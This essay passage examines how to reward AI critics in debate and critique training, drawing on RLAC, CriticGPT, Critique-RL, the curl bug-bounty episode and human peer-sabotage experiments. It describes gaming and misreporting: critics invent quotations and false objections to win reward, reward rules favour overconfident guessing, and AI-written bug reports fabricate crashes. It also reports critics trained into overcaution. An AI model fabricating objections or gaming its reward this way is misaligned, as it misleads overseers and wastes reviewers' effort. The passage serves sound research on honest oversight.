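The critic writes after seeing the proposer's answer, so it can choose the attack that best suits that answer, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues say this asymmetry is partly desirable, because the proposer's solution then has to be overwhelmingly convincing. But it helps the critic whether its objection is true or false.

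Irving and colleagues measured the effect of turn order in a simple game. An honest player and a liar argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge who couldn't see the rest. When the liar could change its story during the game, the honest player won 81.5% of the time if it went second and 67.4% if it went first. When the liar had to commit to one digit at the start, the honest player won 90.4% of the time going second and 87.4% going first. Making the liar commit helped the honest player and cut the advantage of going second from about 14 percentage points to three. Making a critic name one error and stick to it might have a similar effect, though revealing pixels is much simpler than arguing in words, and the players couldn't lie about the pixels themselves.

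Irving and colleagues also suggest having both players speak at once, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged player extra points, as in the board game Go. Letting the proposer reply to a separate critic only gives the proposer the last word instead.

Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques instead, because without a limit their critics won almost every time. They worry that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

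### Why economists favour advocates

Courts and governments often assign people to argue for one side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why this can be cheaper than asking one person for a balanced report. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*. An employer who can't reward effort or evidence directly has to pay according to the final decision. If one investigator finds equally good evidence for and against a change, the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing. So an investigator who has found evidence on one side has little reason to look for evidence on the other.

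Suppose each search costs 1 in effort and finds evidence 40% of the time. An investigator who is paid only when the decision changes has a 40% chance of payment after searching one side. Searching both sides raises the chance to 48%, because the decision changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the employer has to offer 12.5 to make that search worthwhile and pays an average of 6 for work that costs 2. With two advocates, each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A prize of about 4.2 for each is enough, and the employer pays an average of 2 in total. If searches succeeded half the time, no prize for changing the decision would persuade a single investigator to do both searches.

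A model that has to both defend and criticise its own answer may face the same conflict. This is a good reason to have a separate critic that is rewarded for finding faults.

Advocates can also help a decision-maker who knows little. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a well-informed and sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing parties, because they can treat one party's silence as a sign that it is hiding something. For a less sophisticated decision-maker, competition isn't generally enough, but it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The underlying condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, is that somebody must want the truth known, whatever it is. A proposer and a critic meet this condition because the proposer wants the judge to recognise a right answer and the critic wants the judge to recognise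 a wrong one.

However, both theories assume that nobody can forge evidence. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties can hide facts but can't invent them. Beniers and colleagues assume that the parties can do neither. A language model can easily invent a quotation or a calculation. The economic case for advocates is strong when the judge can check what the critic presents, but much weaker when the judge has to take it on trust. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes among its open problems finding the assumptions under which debate fails.

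### Cancelling shared luck

Economists also argue for relative pay because it cancels out conditions that affect all workers equally. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, consider salespeople whose results depend partly on conditions across their region. If the employer pays for sales alone, they all earn less in a bad year. Comparing them with each other removes that effect.

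Suppose shared luck has a variance of 4 and each person's own luck has a variance of 1. The luck in one person's sales has a variance of 5. Shared luck cancels out in the difference between two people's sales, leaving a variance of 2. Without shared luck, the comparison would make things worse by raising the variance from 1 to 2, because each person's pay would also depend on the other's luck. Green and Stokey show that with enough workers, a tournament can do as well as an employer who observes the shared luck.

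A question's difficulty affects every AI model that answers it, regardless of skill. Comparing two answers to the same question removes this shared effect and spares the judge from grading each answer on an absolute scale.

But this doesn't justify rewarding a critic for the proposer's failure. A harder question lowers the proposer's reward and raises the critic's, so comparing their rewards doesn't cancel out the question's difficulty. The developer can cancel it out by comparing several critiques of the same answer, and those critiques can't sabotage one another. Kenton and colleagues sampled several responses from the same point in a debate, which makes such a comparison possible.

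Comparison also does not remove the judge's own preferences. In Kenton and colleagues' test with pairs of solutions, the judge favoured some solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### When people use the critic

The defence-lawyer argument assumes that nobody acts on the critic's objections after training, but developers may want to keep using the critic. Kenton and colleagues themselves suggest that after training models to debate, a developer could sometimes run full debates on the models' later work to catch bad behaviour. A false objection could then lead someone to block a harmless action.

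Code review has the same problem. If the critic objects to all 100 changes and 95 of them are sound, an engineer has to investigate 95 false alarms to find the five real faults. The objections may still contain useful clues, but the engineer can't tell which changes are faulty just from whether the critic objected. A developer could train a separate reviewer for code review and use the combative critic only in training.

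Even then, the model may keep what it learned from writing the critic's text after that text is discarded. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles, so the model that gives the final answers also earned rewards for misleading objections. They warn that when training rewards a model for cheating on coding tasks, the habit could spread to other behaviour, and the same could be true of dishonest criticism. They leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work. Separate models would reduce the risk but need twice the memory.

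## The case for paying only for objections that hold up

The economic case for advocates assumes that nobody can forge evidence. Another group of researchers tries to enforce this assumption for AI critics by checking their claims. On this view, unchecked claims are a bigger problem than rivalry. A critic can be rewarded when the proposer fails, as long as it gets no reward for objections that turn out to be false. *RLAC* is a good test because the critic and the proposer still compete for a single point.

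### One objection at a time

An answer can go wrong in many ways. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, which take a lot of work to check, and a program might fail on any of an unlimited number of inputs, so testing them all is impossible. But if an answer passes the check it is most likely to fail, it probably passes the others too. The method trains a critic to find that check, so the validator needs to run only a few checks.

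A round of training on biographies works as follows:

1. The proposer writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each biography and names the claim it thinks is most clearly false, along with the sentence that contains it. It makes four attempts per biography.
3. The validator confirms that the sentence really makes this claim, then compares the claim with Wikipedia.
4. Training makes the proposer more likely to write biographies like those that passed, and the critic more likely to raise objections like those the validator confirmed.

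Without the first half of step 3, a critic could attribute a false claim to the proposer and collect the point when Wikipedia contradicted it. That requirement keeps critics from being rewarded for inventing quotations from the solution, as they did in the study by Kenton and colleagues.

For code, the critic writes an input that it expects the program to handle wrongly. The validator runs a reference solution on that input and compares its output with the program's. The training problems came without reference solutions, so the researchers had a model write some and kept those that passed the existing tests. A critic can therefore win a point if the bug is in the reference solution instead of the program.

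One biography said that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic wrongly disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it pointed out that the prayer took place in a church hall. In another case, a drawing program had a bug that erased any picture it resized. The untrained critic tested the program on an empty picture, where the bug has no visible effect, while the trained critic tested it on a filled one.

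### What the checks achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. They compared their method with one that checks every fact and one that relies on a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is without checking anything.

| Training method | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Factual accuracy | Calls to the validator |
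|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check what the critic disputes | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Here the critic mainly saved money by reducing the number of calls. Checking every fact took almost six times as many calls, with nearly the same accuracy and slightly more correct facts. Results were similar for articles about medical conditions, where the critic's method reached 95.5% accuracy and exhaustive checking reached 94.5%.

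For code, the researchers used only 2,000 of about 22,000 problems. With the critic's method, the average score on a set of programming benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. A rival method that ran the dataset's own tests on all the problems reached 52.3 and 55.9. The rival method ran about 7.9 million tests, while the critic's method ran 192,000, partly because it used fewer problems.

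### Without the validator, or with a frozen critic

To see how much depends on the validator, the researchers replaced its answers with random ones. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose facts were 61.9% correct before training. Training raised this to 81.7% with the real validator but lowered it to 60.7% with random answers. The rivalry was the same in both runs, so the proposer learned nothing useful from rivalry alone. The test doesn't show how a persuadable judge would do. Unlike random answers, a judge's verdicts usually have some connection with the truth, but they can also teach a critic to deceive.

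In a second test, the proposer trained against a critic that did not learn. Accuracy rose to 82.5%, slightly higher than with a trained critic, but partly because the proposer wrote less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic. On code, the share of this critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the proposer adapted to them, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This supports the argument that continued training keeps a critic from becoming easier to evade.

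By the end of the biography runs, however, most of the trained critic's objections were still spurious. About 60% of the facts it disputed were true, compared with 81% for the frozen critic. Only about 18% of the proposer's facts were false by then, and a critic choosing at random would have been right about that often, so the trained critic's accuracy of about 40% did take skill.

The critic keeps guessing because the prompt tells it to name an error in every biography and there is no penalty for a false objection. This does limited harm in training, because the worst a false objection can do here is let a flawed answer pass, whereas in a debate it can take reward away from a good answer. The guessing would be a bigger problem for someone who had to read the objections.

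### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different way of grounding criticism. People who rate critiques of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or whether the critique missed something worse. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts.

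The same contractors then compared critiques of the altered code. They knew about at least one real bug, so they could easily tell which critiques had found it. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to score highly on that model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters disagreed more often about which critique was better.

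Planting a bug lets a rater check whether a critique found it, but doesn't show whether the critique's other complaints are true. Raters decided how much to lower a critique's overall score for inventing a bug. They had instructions to prefer accurate and concise critiques, but could still prefer one that found the serious bug and also made something up.

McAleese and colleagues added a way to adjust this balance after training. For each piece of code, a search produced 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

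predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and criticises two passages, and another has a rating of 1.4 and criticises five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first scores higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the second scores higher, at 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the bonus catches more real bugs but also produces more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required repeating the whole process at each one.

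OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that contractors preferred the models' critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. But CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, and other reviewers preferred these edited critiques to those written by a person without help more than 60% of the time. The paper also reports that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a bug that wasn't there.

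### Critics with no rival to beat

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) later removed the rivalry altogether. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded a critic when its feedback helped another model, which was not being trained, correct a program. If rivalry were the main problem, such a critic should have had little reason to raise bad objections.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics of mathematical solutions with several rewards based on the revised answer. Some critics became too cautious and encouraged the model revising the solutions to keep its answer. Others became too aggressive, which led the model to correct more wrong answers but also to abandon right ones.

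The reward that produced the aggressive critics was 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a critic thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and that when it recommends a change, the other model fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils half of the right ones. Recommending a change then earns 0.25 on average and leaves 45% of answers correct. Recommending no change earns 0.1 but leaves 50% correct. The reward therefore favors a recommendation that lowers accuracy, even though nobody wants the proposer to fail.

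Xi and colleagues dealt with this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earned 1 for correctly saying whether the original answer was right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earned a reward when the revised answer was correct, plus a smaller one for still getting the verdict right. A Qwen model solved 45.7% of a set of competition problems by itself, 58.4% with this critic, and 53.9% with a critic trained by the method of Xie and colleagues. The two-stage critic judged 85.2% of the original answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for the other critic.

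When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and related safeguards from the second stage, a smaller critic's verdicts became less accurate and its feedback less useful. So judging whether an answer is correct is a separate skill, and a critic may not learn it unless the developer rewards it directly. The drawback is that this reward requires problems with known answers, as did Kenton and colleagues' side experiment, which trained critics on true labels.

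A critic can also give the right grade but invent the issues it lists, so Shao and colleagues added a second model to check those issues. They multiplied the reward for an accurate grade by this model's score, so a critic that grades correctly but makes up every issue gets no reward. The average quality score of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. However, the quality score came from the same kind of model that had supplied the reward, so some of the gain could reflect the critic learning what that kind of model scores highly.

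### A reviewer for working engineers

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its developers explain that people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so they accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They wanted comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

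Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes of an engineer's time later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 5 minutes because the engineer trusts the reviewer less. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 12 minutes, the chance has to be above 88%. If it would waste less than 10, the comment isn't worth making even if the reviewer is certain it's right.

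The balance between missed bugs and false alarms also depends on what the reviewer can see. When the model had the whole codebase and could run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. A reviewer that can run tests can check an objection before raising it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of how many comments were right, since people sometimes ignore good advice or make needless changes. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

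They would apply a different standard during training. They argue that it is acceptable for a checker that supplies rewards to be over-sensitive, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more at that stage than avoiding false alarms. This partly supports the case for combative critics, but they also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a checker may become overly cautious.

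### How large a penalty must be

A developer who can't check every objection can check some and penalise the false ones. Suppose a false objection raises the chance that the judge rejects an answer by 0.2, the critic earns 1 for a rejection, and someone audits one objection in ten. If the audit always recognises a false objection, the penalty F deters it when

0.1 × F > 0.2

The penalty therefore has to exceed 2, twice the most that the critic can win on an answer. The earlier example of 100 answers had the same rise in rejections, and the critic gained 14 points by objecting to all 70 correct answers. With this audit rate and a penalty of 2, it would lose an average of 14 points in penalties, which would cancel that gain.

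Auditing twice as many objections would halve the necessary penalty from 2 to 1. If auditors recognised only half of the false objections they examined, the penalty would instead have to double from 2 to 4.

Rare, heavy penalties may work badly with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others in its group. Suppose a critic writes eight false objections to the same answer and an audit catches one. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that objection's score can't fall below about −2.65, however large the penalty. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh other differences, the other seven get about +0.38 each, so training makes them more likely even though they are also false. Auditing the whole group at once would avoid this, because training could then compare false objections with honest ones.

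If a validator checks every objection and pays 1 for each one it confirms, a much smaller penalty is enough. Suppose it wrongly confirms 10% of false objections. An invented objection earns 1 a tenth of the time and costs F the rest of the time, so the penalty has to satisfy

0.9 × F > 0.1 × 1

If a valid objection earns 1, the penalty for a failed one must exceed about 0.11 to deter a critic from raising objections with a 10% chance of holding up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a general version of this rule for exam-style tests of AI models. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is about 0.11 when t is 0.1 and 9 when t is 0.9. Most of the tests examined in the paper have no penalty, so a model always does best by guessing, as does the critic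 in *RLAC*.

### When penalties fall on true objections

Validators also reject some true objections. Suppose a validator confirms 10% of false objections and rejects 20% of true ones. Even a critic that is certain of its objection then has only an 80% chance of having it confirmed. The table shows how confident the critic must be for objecting to have a higher expected reward than silence, given a reward of 1 for a confirmed objection and 0 for silence.

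| Penalty for a rejected objection | Confidence needed with a perfect validator | Confidence needed with this validator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 57% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 4 | 80% | Speaking never pays |

A small penalty for rejected objections just offsets what a critic gains when the validator mistakenly accepts invented ones, while a large penalty deters the critic from raising even objections it has correctly judged to be valid. When setting a penalty between the two, the developer has to decide whether it is worse to reward invented objections or to lose valid ones.

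The average error rate can also hide a more serious problem, which is that most of the true objections the validator rejects will probably concern subtle errors, because these are harder to confirm. If it rejects 60% of true objections to subtle errors and the penalty is 1, the critic loses 0.2 on average each time it correctly reports one. It would learn to report only obvious errors, which the judge might have noticed without help.

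### Paying for stated confidence

With a fixed penalty, the critic can only speak or stay silent. A developer could instead ask it to state the probability, s, that its objection is true and pay it by a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which it does best on average by stating what it really believes. One such rule pays

- 2s − s² if the objection is true
- −s² if the objection is false

A critic that believes its objection is 70% likely to be true can expect to earn 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 50%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. In general, if the true probability is q and the critic reports s, the average payment is 2qs − s². This is highest, at q², when s equals q.

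If the validator never errs, an invented objection has no chance of being confirmed (q = 0), so stating any confidence above zero earns the critic a negative reward. If the validator wrongly confirms 10% of invented objections, the critic does best to state 10% confidence, which earns it only 0.01 on average. The judge also sees the stated confidence and can give the objection little weight.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property and reward overconfidence. Suppose the critic received 1 minus the absolute difference between its stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the objection is true and 0 if it is false. A critic that is 70% sure of an objection would average 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Shao and colleagues use this formula for grades, where it has a similar effect. A critic that thinks a proof has a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a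 40% chance of deserving 0 does better on average by awarding 1 than 0.5.

A proper scoring rule rewards the critic for reporting its confidence honestly, but not for choosing important objections. The critic earns most for objections it is sure of, so it may prefer to point out an obvious spelling mistake rather than a probable error in the argument. Multiplying the reward by the importance of the error would help, but someone would then have to judge importance.

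Researchers have already tried similar rewards on models that answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that trains a model to give an answer with a calibrated confidence score, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% should be right. The user still needs a rule for acting on that score. A fixed penalty removes the need for that rule but sets the same risk tolerance for every user, and someone checking a bank's security would want to hear about less certain problems than someone tidying a personal notebook.

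### Where no validator exists

This depends on being able to check whether an objection is true. If a developer can easily check every claim in an answer, a critic adds little. Critics are most useful when people can check an objection but not the whole answer. For example, a single failing test can prove that a program is wrong, even if the program is too complex for any number of tests to prove it right.

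Oversight is hardest when people can't reliably check the objection either. A critic might say that a research plan will fail, or that code will be difficult to maintain. No lookup or test can settle such claims right away, and waiting to see what happens may delay the reward by months. Developers usually have another model judge the objection instead, which brings back the problem that the critic can learn to fool the judge.

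Shao and colleagues' work gives some reason for optimism that objections can be checked reliably. Checking a stated flaw in a proof is easier than finding one, and they decided whether each reported flaw was real by a vote across several assessments. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Mathematical proofs are a favourable case, however, because experts largely agree on what counts as a mistake.

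Validators also distort what critics and proposers do. A critic that earns 1 for any confirmed error has no reason to look for a serious one, and *RLAC* penalizes the proposer as much for a wrong date as for a false accusation of a crime. The proposer can avoid penalties by saying less, as it did against the frozen critic, or by being vague. For example, the biography of Wadud calls her "an influential figure in interfaith dialogue", which is hard to disprove.

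### The curl bug bounty

Bug bounties show how people respond to payment for confirmed objections. Until the end of January 2026, the curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, paid people who reported security flaws in it. Reporters could not gain rank by making the maintainers look bad, and they earned nothing for a false report if the maintainers recognised it as false.

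They sent false reports anyway. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by the project's founder and lead developer, describes an AI-written example that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session showing a crash that never happened. Assessing a report can take the maintainers hours or days. When they closed the bounty, they blamed it for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

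The payment rule had no penalty for false reports. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000, an invented report has a 1% chance of being accepted, and an AI model can write one for $1. Each invented report then makes an average profit of $9. If reporters had to put down a $10 deposit and lost it when their report was false, that profit would become a loss of about $1. The deposit would cost a reporter with a 50% chance of being right only $5 on average. It might still put off some honest volunteers. An AI critic in training can't refuse to take part, so a developer can penalise it more freely.

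The false reports largely disappeared after the payments stopped, which might suggest that the money caused them. In March the project returned to HackerOne, where it had previously received reports, but *curl security moves again* (2026) confirmed that the rewards had ended permanently. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been practically gone since spring.

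But AI tools improved over the same months. When someone asked what the project had done to raise the quality of reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". So we can't use the curl case to separate the effect of ending payment from the effect of better models.

Google's experience suggests that payment still matters. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its paid programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. In the same month, an unpaid programme was receiving mostly accurate reports while Google's paid one was receiving mostly invalid ones. The two programmes cover different software and may attract different people, so the comparison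 is suggestive at best. GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

Accurate reports have since become a burden too. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes maintainers close to their limit and asks people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly from 26 October, so that others can help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. A critic with no limit on true objections could overload a validator in the same way. The method in *RLAC* prevents this by fixing the number of objections per answer, which also forces the critic to choose which to raise.

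## What people do when they are paid by rank

The people who sent invented bug reports to curl wanted money, but they had no rivals. Some studies have tested people who did, and the closest parallel to AI agents that answer questions and review each other comes from experiments in which people did some work, assessed their rivals' work and earned more if they ranked higher.

### Counting a rival's envelopes

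In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) gave 160 students, in groups of eight, half an hour to prepare letters for an economics department. Each student filled in form letters, printed them, addressed envelopes by hand and put the letters inside. The students then counted the envelopes in the other seven students' boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box between 0 and 1. An experimenter did the same. Later, a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result recounted the envelopes and judged whether the post could deliver them.

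Some students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, multiplied by a quality rating, so ten envelopes rated 0.8 paid $8. Others competed in a tournament, where the student with the highest total received an extra $25. In one version of the tournament, only the experimenter's assessment counted, so nobody gained by marking a rival down. In the other, pay and the bonus depended on all eight assessments, seven of which came from rivals.

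| Average per student | Piece rates | Tournament, rivals' marks ignored | Tournament, rivals' marks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by rivals | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus made students work harder only when their rivals had no say in who won it. When rivals had a say, students finished fewer envelopes and did them less well than under piece rates. Carpenter and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2010.

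In that last tournament, rivals credited each student with about two fewer good envelopes than the letter carrier did. The drop in real output was larger, with each student producing about 2.7 fewer good envelopes than in the other tournament. Carpenter and colleagues think students held back because they expected unfair marks. Only 60% thought the others would report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. The gap in output between this tournament and piece rates disappeared once the analysis accounted for this expectation. But students answered the question at the end of the session, so some who had done badly may have blamed the marking.

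Few students cheated as much as they could have. The best strategy was to report zero for everyone else, but only nine of the roughly 280 counts in this tournament were zero. Students mostly took a little off the counts of people who were beating them. Someone who had made four more envelopes than the person counting was credited, on average, with about three of those four, while students who had made fewer got a fair count.

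The students were more willing to mark down quality, where a low rating is easier to defend. When a student and a colleague had equal output, students under piece rates rated the colleague's work about 0.04 higher than the letter carrier did, while those in the tournament where ratings counted rated it about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did.

Students also marked each other down by almost one good envelope on average in the tournament where doing so earned them nothing. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition itself provokes a hostile response, which may be unconscious, and that this accounts for 47% of the marking-down in the other tournament. That share is a rough estimate, because the underlying effect is only marginally significant and the calculation assumes that the effects of hostility and self-interest add together.

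### Artists who review each other

In the envelope experiment the winner took the whole bonus. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested a subtler difference between two ways of paying people who succeed. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. Every participant also reviewed three pictures by others, scoring them from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their artists money. One of the researchers describes this set-up in *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation).

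In one condition, every displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the artists whose pictures were displayed split the reward. For example, if four artists split $12, each gets $3, but if one of them can keep another out with a low score, the remaining three get $4 each.

Under the shared reward, many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. The survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) reports that under the fixed reward, reviewers gave direct competitors and other artists similar scores. The artists still reviewed each other and still wanted to be on display, so having work under review doesn't necessarily make a reviewer hostile. The important difference was whether somebody else's success reduced the reviewer's own reward. In the envelope experiment, by contrast, students marked each other down even though they gained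 nothing by it, perhaps because that tournament still had a single winner, while the fixed-reward exhibitions could have any number.

Balietti and colleagues also collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from people outside the experiment. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but these outside raters didn't find them significantly more creative. Under competition, reviewers agreed with each other less and rejected more pictures. The average quality of the pictures on display did not improve, because the additional rejections included good pictures.

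Something similar seems to happen at work. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* cites evidence that employees lowered the grades they gave to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate grades for those who weren't.

### Learning whom to mark down

The artists could cheat easily, because giving a low score to anyone in the same exhibition could only help them. If reviewers have to rank their rivals instead of scoring them, moving one down moves another up, and the best choice depends on the reviewer's own standing.

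Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, studied how people manipulate peer rankings. They expected most students to behave honestly in real coursework, so they ran a game with 55 players from a graduate AI course and told them to manipulate it. In each of five rounds, a player held a number between 1 and 20, which stood for the quality of an imaginary piece of work, and ranked four other players whose numbers they could see. The computer added up everyone's rankings to produce a final order. For the first four rounds, the opponents were programs that ranked honestly, and after each of these rounds the player learned whether their ranking had helped them.

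Suppose you hold a 10 and have to rank players with 16, 12, 7 and 2. An honest ranking puts them in that order. Reversing it gains you nothing on average. A better way to cheat is to rank the players by how far their numbers are from yours, with the furthest first, which gives 2, 16, 7, 12. The player with 16 will probably beat you whatever you do, and the player with 2 is no threat, so you lose little by ranking them both high.

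In the first round, half of the players whose method the researchers could identify reversed the order, and 37% put their closest rivals last. The researchers gave the players a hint after the second round, and by the fourth, 96% put their closest rivals last. In the fifth round the players faced each other, and 16% of those with an identifiable method adjusted their rankings to exploit rivals who used the closest-last method.

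This experiment shows how quickly people can learn to manipulate a ranking, not how often they would choose to. It also suggests that an organiser might not notice the manipulation. Stelmakh and colleagues designed a statistical test for whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would. The test detected the fourth-round manipulation every time when it had honest rankings of the same work for comparison, but its detection rate without them was at most 17% in any round.

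### When most people hold back

People with a strong reason and an easy way to cheat often cheat much less than they could. In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2023) asked 140 people, in groups of five, to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each player then anonymously scored all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10. The player with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor (about $50), and the others received 50 kronor.

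A player who cared only about winning would give themselves 10 and everyone else 0. Suppose all five lists deserve a 5. If everyone scores honestly, each player gets 25 points and chance decides the winner. If only one player scores selfishly, that player wins with 30 points and the others get 20 each.

Only eight of the 140 players did this. The average player cheated a little, by scoring themselves too high or others too low, but the results still reflected the quality of the work. The player with the best list, by a measure based on how rare the ideas were, won 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the player with the worst list never won.

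Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this restraint to a dislike of being thought a cheat. In their model, winners enjoy the prize but suffer in proportion to how much the others believe they cheated. They predicted that players would cheat less if they knew the group would later see everyone's objective score. The results were in that direction, but whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the test.

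Even rare cheating can do a lot of damage when the winner takes everything. Eight selfish players could have decided the result in up to eight of the 28 groups.

### How strongly sabotage responds to the prize

Lazear's theory predicts that a wider gap between the winner's and losers' pay produces more work and more sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tests this most directly, using 336 students in groups of four. One student acted as the employer and set the pay gap. The other three each chose one number that raised their own output and another that lowered the output of both colleagues. Both numbers cost money, and higher numbers cost disproportionately more. Luck also affected output. Each group repeated this 30 times.

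Because the researchers set the costs and the amount of luck, they could calculate what purely selfish workers would do and compare it with what the students did.

| Change when the prize spread widens by 100 | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +29.2 | +11.0 |
| Sabotage | +8.3 | +4.1 |
| Output per worker | +12.5 | +3.0 |

As the spread in pay widened, sabotage rose about half as fast as the theory predicts, and effort rose only 38% as fast. Because each unit of sabotage harmed two colleagues, it cancelled about three-quarters of the additional work, compared with 57% in the theory. An employer who widened the spread therefore got about a quarter of the expected improvement.

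When the employer chose the higher of two total wage bills, which raised everybody's pay, students worked harder, as if to return a favour, but they didn't sabotage each other any less. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that extra effort both pleases the employer and helps a worker win, whereas giving up sabotage would please the employer but make the worker less likely to win.

The absolute amount of sabotage in this experiment is hard to interpret. Students who received the same pay whatever they produced had no financial reason to sabotage anyone, and the theory predicts that they wouldn't. Yet they chose an average sabotage level of 5.7 out of 50, and paid to do so. When an experimenter gives people an option that only reduces someone else's output, some will use it out of curiosity or because they think they are supposed to. The instructions also gave the two choices neutral labels,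 A and B. In a version that called the second one "sabotage", the average across all pay schemes fell from 9.5 to 7.1.

The envelope and art experiments are more convincing on this point because they had no such control. Participants had a legitimate job, assessing other people's work, and any who used it for sabotage had to think of that themselves.

### Rank without money, and help withheld

Some people will spend resources to harm a rival even when rank earns them nothing. Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid participants a fixed wage for a task. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler's description of the results, participants performed better once they knew how they ranked, but performance dropped well below that level when they could also spend resources to impair others' performance and so climb the ranking. The drop came partly from the sabotage itself and partly from people trying less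 because they expected to be sabotaged. Removing prize money from a contest may therefore not stop sabotage if everyone can still see the ranking.

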